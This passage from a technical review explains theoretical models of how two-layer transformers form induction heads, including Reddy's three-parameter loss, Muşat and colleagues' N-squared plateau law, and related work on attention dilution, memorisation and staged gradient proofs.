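The reduced model reached the in-context solution on two of six seeds. On the other four, it improved slowly and ended at a worse solution. The full transformer behaved the same way over several combinations of *C* and *N*. It learned the task reliably when *C* was larger than *N* and unreliably when they were equal.

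The formula gives the reason. With *C* = *N* the last term in the loss disappears, and with it the initial slope for *o*. Near the origin, the loss becomes

$$L\approx\log 8-0.0057\,o\,m$$

This is the two-factor saddle point of the product model. Two factors are enough because the untrained first layer already passes on a ninth of the right item, so *p* doesn't have to grow first. The loss falls equally well whether *o* and *m* are both positive or both negative, so small differences in their starting values decide which way training goes. If both become positive, training leads to the induction circuit. If both become negative, the second layer learns to attend less to the correct label, and the classifier learns to pick the label it receives least of. That strategy works a little, but even at its best, a given size of *o* gives the correct label only a sixteenth of the advantage it gives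 in the finished circuit.

The good path is also slow, taking about 800 time units to grow from 0.01 to 1, while the run with 32 labels finished in 100. The coupling between *o* and *m* is almost the same in both (0.0057 and 0.0060), so nearly all the difference comes from the missing push on *o*.

Reddy calls the easy first step an intrinsic curriculum because the network's own training in effect produces a simpler task before the hard one. He suggests that chains of such steps might help language models acquire more complex abilities, which nobody had tested at that point. The evidence for the first step is good but small in scale. The theory, the reduced network and the full network agree, with six seeds per setting. This partial solution helps because it trains *o*, which the finished circuit also needs. Partial solutions don't always help, and work on in-context unigram statistics has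 found one that delays the circuit.

### What the formula leaves out

Reddy calls the loss phenomenological, meaning that he wrote it to capture the behaviour of the reduced network and did not derive it from the training of the transformer's weights. Muşat and colleagues later tried to derive it that way for the same three parameters. The loss ignores the randomness of training on small batches of data and treats different items as perfectly distinct, although their vectors overlap a little because they have limited length.

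The formula also simplifies the untrained first layer. When *p* is zero, every token's buffer holds an average of everything up to that token, so all the tokens after the right item also contain a trace of it. The formula gives these tokens a score of zero, which makes the matching step look somewhat easier at the start than it is.

Reddy's last caveat concerns weight tying, a common technique in which a language model uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them as predictions. The classifier's vectors then line up with the labels from the start, so *o* starts large, and Reddy suggests that the slow phase may become unnecessary. In the formula, starting *o* at 5 shortens the wait by roughly half but does not remove it, because *m* and *p* still begin at zero.

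### A race against memorisation

Reddy's sequences of new classes prevented the model from solving the whole task by memorisation. In ordinary training, a model can solve the task by memorising or by generalising, and the two compete. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studied this competition in a smaller model.

They gave each item and its label to the network as a single token, so that one attention layer was enough and *p* was no longer needed. There were two labels, +1 and −1, and the training data drew on a fixed stock of *K* labelled items. In their model, one part of the network memorises the stock, another matches the query with the context, and the two simply add their scores. With *m* and *o* for matching and output as before, the early stage of training follows

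$$\frac{do}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{m}-c_2\,o\right),\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,o\,e^{m}$$

Here *c*₁ is the average probability that the memorising part still assigns to the wrong label, and *c*₂ is a number between zero and one. *c*₁ starts at about one half and falls towards zero as memorisation proceeds. This slows the changes described by both equations, because little error remains for the attention layer to correct. In-context learning never develops if memorisation finishes first.

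The wait follows in a few lines if we drop the *c*₂ term. Dividing the second equation by the first gives *dm*/*do* = *o*, so *m* = *m*₀ + *o*²/2, where *m*₀ is the starting value of *m*. Putting this back into the first equation and integrating over all *o* from zero upwards, with *c*₁ = ½, gives

$$t\approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-m_0}$$

The exponential makes *o* and *m* grow so explosively that they diverge in a finite time, so a single attention softmax also produces the cliff. The wait is proportional to *N*, the number of examples in the context. It also depends exponentially on the starting value, so ordinary random differences between seeds should produce a few very late runs. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 100 seeds of the one-layer transformer for each of several context lengths and found both effects. The wait was also proportional to *N* in a two-layer transformer.

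The model also predicts how varied the data must be for the network to learn in context instead of memorising. In separate measurements, the memorising part took a time that grew as about *K*^0.7. The matching part takes a time proportional to *N*, so the two times should be equal when *K* is proportional to *N*^(1/0.7), or *N*^1.43. The exponent measured in the transformer was 1.41. Near the threshold, which was about 10,000 items for *N* = 100, some of roughly 250 training runs with different seeds learned in context fairly early and others never did, with few in between. The agreement between the exponents is impressive for a model with two attention parameters, but the prediction relies on the measured value of 0.7, which no theory yet explains.

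One of Nguyen and Reddy's tests closely parallels the case *C* = *N* and gave the same result, although the task and its partial solution were different. In random sequences, one of the two labels is usually a little more common than the other, and the query's own label is slightly more likely to be the common one because the count includes its example. This gives *o* its first push. When they gave every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind, the push vanished, the origin became a saddle point, and far fewer seeds learned to use the context.

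Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) later intervened in the race directly. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network first used in-context unigram statistics and then memorised the chains. With more, it formed a statistical induction head. Slowing only the learning of previous-token attention roughly doubled this threshold. Telling the network which chain it was looking at, which makes memorising easier, raised the threshold tenfold. A race predicts that both interventions would raise the threshold. A shortage of memory can't easily explain the first result, because slowing the learning left the network's architecture unchanged.

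### Which way off the saddle

Gibson and colleagues also revised the account of how training leaves the plateau. They reduced the transformer to eight parameters plus a set of position preferences for each layer, and trained it on a new chain for each sequence. The reduced model still plateaued at in-context unigram statistics before its loss dropped abruptly. Nearly all the change in its attention layers came from the same two strengths, *p* and *m*.

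On that plateau, both layers attend evenly to everything. A simple averaging argument suggests that small changes in *p* and *m* affect the loss only through their product. The plateau would then be a saddle point with two equally good exits, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative. In practice the network always took the positive one. A more careful calculation explains why, by finding two weak biases in the data:

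$$\frac{dm}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1}{3N}$$

*N* is now the length of the sequence, *H*_N is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*N*, and *I* and *F*₁ are positive numbers that depend on the chains. *F*₁ is about 0.08 in the paper's setting.

The parameter *p* grows at first because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in one step before the current one. Attending to the preceding token therefore improves prediction a little, for a reason unrelated to copying. The parameter *m* grows because of states that often follow the current one. Wherever one of these states occurs, the average of the sequence up to that point contains slightly more of the current state than usual, so even a first layer with unfocused attention gives the second layer something to match. Once both parameters are of order one, the softmax functions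 dominate and the loss drops abruptly.

To test this, Gibson and colleagues redrew the second-to-last state of every sequence at random, which removes the first bias but not the second. As the theory predicted, *m* still grew in proportion to time, while *p*, whose growth now depends on *m*, grew with the square of time.

In the 2023 model, the "easy first step" is a partial solution that trains a component the finished circuit later uses. Here the first push on *p* comes mainly from a direct route between the first layer and the output, which the finished circuit doesn't use. Gibson and colleagues call such biases "fortuitously oriented". If they are right, a task whose statistics pushed *p* the other way could leave a network stuck for much longer, even with a good partial solution available.

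In their theory, the wait is about *N*/log *N* when the network predicts only the last token of each sequence. Increasing *N* from 256 to 1,024 tokens should then multiply the wait by about 3.2. When the network predicts every token, as language models do in training, the estimate becomes 2*N*/(log *N*)². Simulations with plain gradient descent and simple relative position preferences agreed with the theory, but more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings produced effects that the theory doesn't capture. Language models use both, so researchers can't yet use these formulas to predict when induction heads will appear in them.

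## Gradient flow on three parameters and the length of the plateau

Muşat and colleagues studied a simplified transformer and proved most of the steps needed to reduce gradient descent on its weight matrices to three parameters similar to Reddy's. They derived from the resulting equations that the length of the plateau grows with the square of the number of examples in the context.

### A task with built-in symmetry

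As in Reddy's task, each sequence lists *N* item–label pairs and ends with a query item. Items and labels are new random vectors of length *D* in every sequence, so there is nothing to memorise. The network has to output the label vector itself, and the loss is the squared distance between its output and the correct label.

Every item also has a random position vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. The query has no position vector. Since these vectors are also new in every sequence, the network can't rely on fixed positions and has to learn that a label belongs to the item whose position vector is the swapped version of the label's. This rule stands in for "attend to the preceding token".

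The network has two attention layers with one head each and a final output matrix. It uses merged key-query matrices and has no value matrices. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream rather than adding it as in an ordinary transformer, so the vector at each position grows from 2*D* entries to 4*D* and then 8*D*. A token's own content, the content copied by the first layer and the content retrieved by the second therefore occupy separate entries. Muşat and colleagues compare this to a residual stream with so many dimensions that all its contents are almost perpendicular to each other.

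### From 28*D*² weights to 19 numbers

The network has 28*D*² weights, or 28,672 when *D* is 32. Muşat and colleagues proved that if all of them start at zero and training follows the average loss over all possible data, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace for any *D* and *N*.

The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose we rotate or reflect all item and label vectors in the same way, with an orthogonal matrix *E*. Random vectors have no preferred direction, so the distribution of the data stays the same, and so does the average gradient. But transforming the data also transforms each block *G* of the gradient that links one item or label to another, so the block must satisfy

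$$G=E\,G\,E^{\top}\quad\text{for every orthogonal }E$$

A matrix that stays the same when any axis is reflected or any two axes are exchanged must be a multiple of the identity matrix *I*. Reflecting one axis flips the sign of the off-diagonal entries in that axis's row and column, so these entries must be zero. Exchanging two axes exchanges two diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal.

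For position vectors, the proof allows only transformations that respect the swapping of halves. This leaves two possible patterns, the identity and the swap matrix *M*. Blocks that link content to position must be zero, because we can flip the sign of all the items and labels without touching the positions. The first layer's matrix, for example, always has the form

$$W^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1 I&0\\0&\alpha_2 I+p\,M\end{pmatrix}$$

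Zero weights have this form, and each gradient step adds a matrix of the same form, so the weights keep it throughout training. The first layer has three multipliers, the second has twelve, and the output matrix has four.

Muşat and colleagues then trained the network on random samples of data and found the predicted structure in its weights. Only three of the 19 parameters ended up large, the previous-token, matching and output parameters (*p*, *m* and *o*). When the researchers held the other 16 at zero and trained these three alone, the curves looked almost the same and the circuit formed slightly sooner, so in this task the circuit can form without the other 16. These findings are experimental, and the theorem does not cover them.

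### The equations

To get exact equations, Muşat and colleagues assumed that only *p*, *m* and *o* can change, that all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and that the query always refers to the last pair. They also stopped positions from attending to themselves. The correct label then receives second-layer attention *a*, each of the other 2*N* − 1 tokens receives *b*, and the loss is

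$$L=(1-oa)^2+(2N-1)\,o^2b^2$$

$$a=\frac{s}{s+2N-1},\qquad b=\frac{1}{s+2N-1},\qquad s=\exp\!\left(\frac{m\,e^{p}}{e^{p}+2N-2}\right)$$

The first term of the loss measures how far the correct label falls short of full strength in the output, and the second measures how much else the output contains. The two attention softmaxes are nested as in Reddy's formula. His third softmax, in the classifier, is absent because the loss here is a squared distance.

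At the start, all three numbers are zero and the loss is 1. As long as attention stays nearly even and *N* is large, the gradient-flow equations simplify to

$$\frac{do}{dt}\approx\frac{1-o}{N},\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}\approx\frac{o\,e^{p}}{2N^2},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}\approx m\,\frac{dm}{dt}$$

As in Reddy's model, *o* moves first because the untrained second layer averages over the context. Here the right label makes up 1/(2*N*) of that average, so raising *o* lowers the loss at a rate of only about 1/*N*. While the second layer still averages, the loss is lowest at *o* = 1, where it equals 1 − 1/(2*N*), or 0.97 for 16 pairs.

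Once *o* has grown, better matching also lowers the loss. But the untrained first layer copies the right item into its label's position at a strength of only about 1/(2*N*), and the second layer dilutes that label by another factor of 2*N*, so the slope for *m* is of order 1/*N*². The slope for *p* is even smaller at first because it is also proportional to *m*.

Muşat and colleagues proved that for long contexts the parameters always pass one half in the order *o*, *m*, *p*. The first takes time of order *N*, and the other two take time of order *N*².

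### What doubling the context does

The theorem doesn't give the constants, but they follow from the simplified equations. Dividing the equation for *p* by the one for *m* gives *dp*/*dm* ≈ *m*, so *p* ≈ *m*²/2. Putting this into the equation for *m*, with *o* close to 1, gives

$$t\approx N+2N^2\int_0^{m}e^{-x^2/2}\,dx$$

The extra *N* is the delay while *o* grows. As *m* goes to infinity, the integral approaches a finite limit, and the wait approaches √(2π) *N*², or about 2.5*N*². Following the full equations numerically gives roughly these times:

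| Event | *N* = 16 | *N* = 32 | Leading term for large *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *o* passes ½ | 11 | 22 | 0.69*N* |
| *m* passes ½ | 260 | 1,010 | 0.96*N*² |
| *p* passes ½ | 450 | 1,780 | 1.7*N*² |
| Loss falls to ½ | 630 | 2,510 | 2.5*N*² |

Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau four times as long, and going from 16 pairs to 128 makes it 64 times as long. If every training step uses the same number of sequences, each doubling multiplies the amount of data needed by eight, because each sequence is also twice as long.

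The transition is abrupt. With 16 pairs, the loss takes about 610 time units to fall from 1 to 0.93, and then about 20 more to reach 0.1.

Muşat and colleagues define the arrival of in-context learning as the moment when all three parameters have passed one half. In the example with 16 pairs, this happens at about time 450, when the loss is still 0.97. By then, first-layer attention to the right item has risen only from 3% to 5%. The definition gives the right power of *N*, since the drop in loss also comes at a time proportional to *N*², but it places the event well before any visible change. Muşat and colleagues also remark that *p* emerges quickly once the other two exist, but *p* reaches one half 0.75*N*² later than *m* does, and only its final rise is fast.

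As in Reddy's formula, *p* reaches one half last, yet first-layer attention reaches 50% shortly before second-layer attention does.

Muşat and colleagues measured emergence times for several values of *N* and found the growth predicted by the *N*² law. But they left only the three parameters free, used the same perpendicular vectors, and kept the query on the last pair. The experiment therefore confirms that they solved their equations correctly, but not that an unrestricted transformer follows the same law.

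### A plateau without a saddle point

As in Reddy's standard setting, the origin isn't a saddle point here, because *o* has a slope of 1/*N* there. Training then brings *o* close to 1 while *m* and *p* stay near zero. The slope for *o* vanishes there, but *m* still has a slope of about 1/(2*N*²), which is 1/512 for 16 pairs. During the plateau, the parameters move very slowly because the loss is nearly flat, but they never come close to a point where the gradient is zero.

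As the starting weights get smaller, the wait therefore approaches 2.5*N*², whereas near a saddle point it would grow without limit.

This difference comes partly from merging the key and query matrices. With separate key and query weights, *m* would be a product and could not leave zero, and the same would be true of *o* with separate value and output weights. Real transformers keep these matrices separate, so the size of their starting weights should matter more than it does here.

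### What the other assumptions may hide

Muşat and colleagues treat the zero start as an approximation to small random weights. With several heads per layer, this approximation can fail badly, because heads that start identical receive identical gradients and stay identical. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) demonstrated this in a one-layer network that had to learn several attention patterns. Smaller starting values for the attention matrices slowed learning, and at exactly zero the network learned only the most important pattern. Muşat and colleagues' network has one head per layer, so it avoids this problem but can't show how heads compete or divide the patterns among themselves.

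Starting at zero also removes the differences between random seeds. In the simplified equations, a starting value *p*₀ multiplies the wait by *e*^(−*p*₀), so the wait is about 40% shorter if *p* starts at 0.5 and about 65% longer if it starts at −0.5.

Putting the query on the last pair probably makes the wait longer. The untrained first layer copies an item into its label much more strongly when the label is early in the sequence, because fewer tokens precede it. With 16 pairs, the initial slope for *m* averaged over all query positions is nearly four times the slope with the query on the last pair, and this ratio grows with the logarithm of *N*. This suggests a wait of about *N*²/log *N* for random queries.

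Assuming that the vectors are perpendicular requires *D* to be at least 2*N* and makes the loss the same for every sequence. Like Reddy's formula, this assumption leaves out the accidental overlap between tokens, which grows with the context in a real network with vectors of fixed length. The *N*² law doesn't include this extra difficulty, and it has no term for vector length or vocabulary size.

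The equations leave out batch noise and also Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers, which adapts the step size for each weight. Experiments on a simpler task have shown that changing the optimiser can change the exponent as well as the constant.

The choice of loss also affects the wait. With squared error, *o* settles at 1 during the plateau, but with the usual cross-entropy loss, as in Reddy's formula, *o* keeps growing and steadily strengthens the slope for *m*. If the number of possible labels grows in proportion to *N*, the same calculation for his formula gives a wait proportional to *N*^1.5, so doubling *N* multiplies the wait by 2.8 instead of 4.

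The data can lower the exponent further. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues derived a wait of about *N*/log *N*. One likely reason is that a longer sequence over a fixed set of states contains more useful matches as well as more distractions, whereas Muşat and colleagues' task has exactly one useful label however long the context is. In general, dilution by the context sets the length of the plateau, while the power of *N* depends on the task, the loss and the optimiser.

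### Sequence length, dimension and repetition

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) isolates the dilution in an even simpler model with one attention layer. The input is a sequence of *T* random vectors of length *d*, and the target is a fixed matrix times the last vector. The network has to learn the matrix and learn to attend only to the last position. It has one adjustable attention score per position, so the content of the tokens doesn't affect where it attends.

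Two numbers describe its training. One is *w*, the amount of the right matrix it has learned, and the other is Δ, the lead of the last position's score over the others. Both start at zero. While attention is still spread out, the last position gets a share of about *e*^Δ/*T*, and for large *d*

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{e^{\Delta}}{\sqrt d\,T},\qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt}\approx\frac{w\,e^{\Delta}}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

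The matrix has to start learning first, since attending to the right token is worthless to a network that can't yet use it. Each number then speeds up the other. Zucchet and colleagues estimated the escape time by replacing *e*^Δ with 1 + Δ, which gives

$$t\approx\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right)$$

where ε is the fraction by which the loss has fallen. The approximation is good early on, but it overestimates the full plateau because it leaves out the exponential acceleration. Keeping the exponential gives Δ ≈ *w*²/2, just as *p* ≈ *m*²/2 above, and a wait of about 1.25 √*d* *T*. For *T* = 4,096 and *d* = 64, this comes to about 41,000 time units, compared with about 44,000 from the power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations. Their own formula gives about 178,000 at the threshold they used, ε = 0.8. The scaling is right in any case: doubling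 the sequence length doubles the wait, and quadrupling the dimension also doubles it.

The comparison with Muşat and colleagues shows that the square comes from having two attention layers in series. Each untrained layer dilutes the useful signal by a factor of the sequence length.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers on versions of this task, and on associative recall, where the network has to complete a list of pairs and therefore needs an induction circuit. They fitted a power law in each case.

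| Setting | Exponent of sequence length | Exponent of dimension | Effect of doubling the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer toy model | 0.99 | 0.49 | ×2.0 |
| One-layer transformer, stochastic gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 | ×2.1 |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 | ×1.5 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 | ×1.7 |
| Associative recall | 2.25 (number of pairs) | 0.79 (vocabulary size) | ×4.8 |

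Longer sequences delay learning in every setting, but the toy model's exponents don't apply outside it. Adam nearly halves the exponent for length and was up to almost a hundred times faster on the hardest versions of the task.

The result for associative recall is the closest independent support for the *N*² law. It comes from transformers with all their usual parts, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest the same cause, two sparse attention patterns that the network has to learn together. But the agreement may be partly accidental, because they chose the learning rate separately for each setting and found that long lists and large vocabularies needed smaller rates. Smaller rates mean more training steps, which would raise the fitted exponent. Nguyen and Reddy found a wait proportional to *N* in a two-layer transformer, but on a different task.

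Repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant token appears *B* times in the context, an untrained attention layer gives it *B* times as much weight, and the plateau lasts as long as it would for a sequence of length *T*/*B*. The simulations matched this almost exactly. Words in natural text tend to appear in bursts, and Muşat and colleagues suggest that these bursts may similarly shorten the effective context.

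The other kind of repetition is across sequences. Suppose that in a fraction *r* of the training sequences the relevant token is always the same vector. The network learns how to handle that vector early, its attention to the right position rises sooner, and this helps it learn everything else. The plateau is then proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{r^2d+(1-r)^2}}$$

With *d* = 64, repeating the vector in a tenth of the sequences shortens the plateau by 17%, and repeating it in half of them does so by 75%. The gain also appears on test data with no repetition, but it is temporary because the network learns the remaining directions more slowly later.

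In associative recall, repetition within the context made the circuit emerge up to four times as fast, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast, again measured on test data without repetition. Too much repetition led the network to learn shortcuts. For example, when the query appears several times in the list, the network can pick the most frequent value, which fails when every pair appears once.

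### Supplying the attention pattern

If diluted attention causes the plateau, giving the network the correct attention pattern should remove most of it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task with 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits, each of which depends on three of the random bits. A one-layer transformer learned the output bits in sudden jumps separated by long plateaus. Adding a constant to the attention scores of the correct positions before the softmax made the loss fall smoothly and almost at once.

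They also trained transformers on cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to the states of their neighbours. With the number of tokens per batch held fixed, lengthening the rows made the loss fall abruptly instead of smoothly. At 512 cells per row, the model learned immediately only with the added scores. Both results fit the dilution account, although neither task requires the two-layer induction circuit. Adding the scores corresponds to starting *p* at a large value in the equations of Muşat and colleagues, which cuts the wait from order *N*² to order *N*.

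Aoyama and colleagues found that language models trained on ordinary text with longer contexts formed induction heads after fewer updates, though after more tokens. The *N*² law predicts more updates. A longer stretch of ordinary text contains more repetition and more tokens to predict, whereas neither increases with *N* in the three-parameter model.

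## What the first gradient steps teach each layer

The three-parameter models track one number for each step of the circuit and assume that these are the parts of the weight matrices that matter. Other papers keep the whole matrices and work out which entries the gradient raises first. To keep the math manageable, most of them train one layer at a time or take a single large gradient step on each layer. These papers explain well why each layer moves towards the induction circuit, but their training schedule can itself produce a plateau.

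### Weight matrices as lists of associations

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences that mix global and in-context statistics. The vocabulary was the 65 characters of a small Shakespeare corpus, and most characters followed each other as often as they do in that corpus. Each sequence also had a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same output character always followed a given trigger, but the pairing was new in every sequence, so the network had to find it in the context.

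From the trigger's second occurrence onwards, a two-layer transformer predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy when all sequences shared the same triggers and 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

To see what each matrix learns, Bietti and colleagues treated it as an associative memory, a list of pairs of vectors:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j\,u_i^{\top}$$

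Each term is an outer product, a matrix that turns the vector *u*ᵢ into *v*ⱼ, and α is the strength of that association. If the *u* vectors are nearly perpendicular, multiplying *W* by one of them gives the *v* vectors associated with it, weighted by strength, with little contribution from the other terms. Random vectors with many dimensions meet this condition fairly well.

The induction circuit then consists of three lists of associations. The first layer's key-query matrix links each position to the one before it. The second layer's key-query matrix links each token to the copied version of the same token, and its output matrix links each retrieved token to the prediction of that token. The numbers *p*, *m* and *o* are the strengths of these three lists, assuming that all the associations in a list grow together.

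Bietti and colleagues froze the token vectors and most value matrices at their random starting values, merged keys and queries, and added a simple feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately and can store global bigram statistics. When they trained the remaining weights together, the feed-forward layer learned the global bigrams within the first iterations. The output matrix also improved early, but this helped the in-context predictions only slightly, and the full circuit took longer to form.

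### Three steps, starting from the output

They then trained on the trigger outputs alone, without the feed-forward layer, and kept some matrices frozen for the first 300 iterations. The two key-query matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix learned the right associations on its own, although accuracy stayed poor. The second layer's key-query matrix was easier to learn before the first layer's than after. This suggests that the matrices are learned in the order *o*, *m*, *p*, the same order Muşat and colleagues later proved for their parameters.

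A short calculation shows where the gradient gets this information. Take a matrix *W* that turns an input *x* into a prediction. One step of gradient descent changes it in proportion to

$$\sum_k P(y=k)\,w_k\,(\mu_k-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}$$

where *w*ₖ is the output vector for token *k*, μₖ is the average input when *k* is the right answer, and μ̂ₖ is the average input weighted by the probability that the model currently gives to *k*. The matrix therefore learns to link *k* to whatever is unusually common in the input when *k* is the answer. Anything that is equally common for all answers cancels out.

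Bietti and colleagues applied this to sequences that each have one trigger and end at its second occurrence, with all other choices uniformly random. They took one gradient step on each matrix in turn.

The first gradient step updates the output matrix. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tokens and 100 positions. A given token makes up 0.1% of the context on average. When that token is the right answer, it must have already followed the trigger once, so its average share is about 1.1%. The untrained second layer passes on these average shares, and the output matrix learns to predict the same token that the layer retrieves.

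The second step updates the second layer's key-query matrix. Suppose the right token is at position 50 of 100. The untrained first layer has stored an average of the first 50 tokens there. One of them is the trigger, so the trigger's share is 2%, compared with an average of about 0.7% across all 100 positions. With the updated output matrix, attending to the right token now lowers the loss, so the gradient strengthens the match between the trigger and its copied version.

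The third step updates the first layer. Because the trigger always comes directly before the right answer, attending one position back reliably raises the right position's score, while attending to any other position raises it only by coincidence. The signal at position *t* also contains a factor of 1/*t*, which fits another result of the freezing experiments, that the first layer learned early positions much faster than late ones.

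After the first two steps, the predictions are still close to random. The second layer attends to everything from the trigger's first occurrence onwards, and the model most often predicts the trigger itself. The loss would therefore stay nearly flat for two steps and fall on the third, so the weights can make progress while the loss barely changes. But the plateau lasts two steps only because the derivation uses one sufficiently large step per matrix, so we can't use it to predict how long ordinary training with small steps would take.

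The derivation is also informal. Its error bound for the second step is small enough only if the vocabulary is much larger than the square of the sequence length, but the experiments used a vocabulary of 65 characters and sequences of length 256. Bietti and colleagues note that a finer calculation could tighten the bound. The experiments suggest that the mechanism works far outside the range the derivation covers.

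In the experiments, the delay also depended on the data. Learning was slower with fewer triggers or rarer ones, apparently because the output matrix was then trained on fewer examples. It was also slower when the triggers varied between sequences, because the second layer then had to learn to match more tokens.

### Mutual information in the first layer's gradient

A year later, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) gave a full proof for a related task in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. They used sequences in which each token depends on one earlier token, its parent. The parent's position is the same in every sequence, but the rule linking parent and child is a new random Markov chain for each sequence. If the parent is always the preceding token, a statistical induction head solves the task. The task resembles Reddy's if each label's parent is the item before it.

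Their network has two attention layers with merged keys and queries. The first layer has an adjustable score *A*ᵢⱼ for each pair of positions. The second layer's matrix starts as a small positive number *m*₀ times the identity matrix. The output step is fixed in its finished form, so *o* plays no part. The first stage trains only the first layer, and the second stage trains only the second layer.

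For small steps and long sequences, the first stage follows

$$\frac{dA_{ij}}{dt}\approx\frac{m_0}{ST}\,a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij}-\sum_l a_{il}\,g_{il}\Big)$$

Here *S* is the number of possible tokens, *T* is the sequence length, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention that position *i* pays to position *j*. A score grows if its *g* is above the attention-weighted average. At the parent's position, *g* is exactly the chi-squared mutual information between parent and child:

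$$g_{\text{parent}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{P(s,s')^2}{P(s)\,P(s')}\right]-1$$

*P*(*s*, *s*′) is the probability that the parent is *s* and the child is *s*′, and the outer average is over the random chains. If the two tokens are independent, *P*(*s*, *s*′) equals *P*(*s*)*P*(*s*′) and the result is zero. The more strongly the tokens depend on each other, the larger the result.

In an example with two tokens, A and B, the parent is the preceding token. In half the sequences, each token repeats the one before it with probability 0.8, and in the other half with probability 0.2. In a repeating sequence, the pairs AA and BB each have probability 0.4, and AB and BA each have probability 0.1. If neighbouring tokens were independent, all four would have probability 0.25. The formula gives 2 × 0.16/0.25 + 2 × 0.01/0.25 − 1 = 0.36, and the alternating sequences give the same value.

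Tokens two positions apart agree with probability 0.68, and the information falls to 0.13. This decline is an example of the data processing inequality, because each further random step can lose information but cannot add it.

| Positions back | Mutual information | *g* in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 |

Nichani and colleagues proved that *g* is always smaller at other positions than at the parent, although at those positions it isn't the mutual information itself. In the example, attending two positions back helps in the repeating sequences and does equal harm in the alternating ones, so its *g* is zero. The preceding token's *g* is clearly the largest, and its score grows fastest from the first step onwards.

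This equation also produces an abrupt change in attention. Suppose a position can attend to 100 tokens, and the smaller values of *g* at the other positions are ignored. With time measured in units of *ST*/(*m*₀*g*), attention to the preceding token takes about 94 units to rise from 1% to 10%, but only about 26 more to reach 90%. The softmax causes this, because a token's score gets little gradient when the token gets little attention. The loss barely changes during the rise, because the second layer still attends almost evenly to everything while *m* is held at *m*₀.

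In the second stage, *m* grows until it is of order log *T*, and the loss falls. According to the theorem, the final loss exceeds the best possible value by at most about log *T*/*T*^(*c*γ) for long enough sequences and suitable learning rates and stage lengths. Here *c* is a constant and γ reflects how rare the rarest transitions are. In the preceding-token case, first-layer attention to the parent ends within about 1/*T* of 100%.

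The proof derives what each layer learns, but the schedule determines the loss curve's shape. The flat part lasts as long as the first stage, and the mathematician chooses when that stage ends. The proof also assumes that *m*₀ is positive. With a negative *m*₀, the same equation would push attention away from the parent. Gibson and colleagues later explained the positive sign by the weak biases in the data.

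Nichani and colleagues also trained the full two-layer network by ordinary gradient descent, without fixing the unused entries at zero. The trained network had the same three blocks of large weights that their reduced model assumes. This supports the reduction, but it is evidence about the final weights, not about how fast training reaches them.

### Several parents and several heads

In real text, a token depends on more than the one before it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) extended the proof in *Unveiling Induction Heads* to chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones. Their transformer has several first-layer heads, a feed-forward layer with simplified normalisation (rescaling to a standard size), and a second attention layer with a single adjustable number, which corresponds to *m*.

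In the finished network, each head copies the token from one fixed distance back. The feed-forward layer selects which of these tokens to use, and the second layer attends to earlier positions with the same selected history. The feed-forward layer learns this selection in the first stage of training, the heads sharpen their attention in the second, and *m* grows in the third.

The feed-forward layer has one weight for every set of earlier positions up to a given size. During the first stage, the weight of the best set grows exponentially relative to all the others. The best set is the one that maximises a modified mutual information:

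$$\tilde I(\mathcal S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{e}\frac{P(e\mid Z_{\mathcal S})^2}{P(e)}-1\right)P(Z_{\mathcal S})\right]$$

*Z* is the history at the positions in the set, and *e* runs over the possible next tokens. The bracket measures how informative that history is, and the factor *P*(*Z*) penalises histories that are rare. If there are three possible tokens and all histories of a given length are equally common, a pair of earlier tokens beats a single one only if it carries more than three times as much information. The penalty makes sense because a longer history recurs less often in a limited context, leaving fewer matches to average over.

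When each token in a chain depends on two predecessors, the network can therefore learn to match on only one of them. The simpler models can't predict this feature of the circuit.

The proof assumes that each head already attends more to its own target position than to the others, which Chen and colleagues describe as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads. But with three heads and a window of three positions, their formula requires each head to start with at least 98.9% of its attention on its final target. The second stage therefore only completes a nearly finished pattern, so the theorem can't explain how a previous-token head develops from even attention.

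The loss curve again depends on the schedule. The second layer's scalar parameter starts at no more than about *L*^(−3/2), where *L* is the context length, and stays fixed for the first two stages. During those stages, the output is almost exactly the average of the context, whatever the earlier layers learn. Chen and colleagues say they use stages mainly for analytical convenience, and report that networks with all parameters trained at once converged to similar solutions.

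### From a fixed rule to copying

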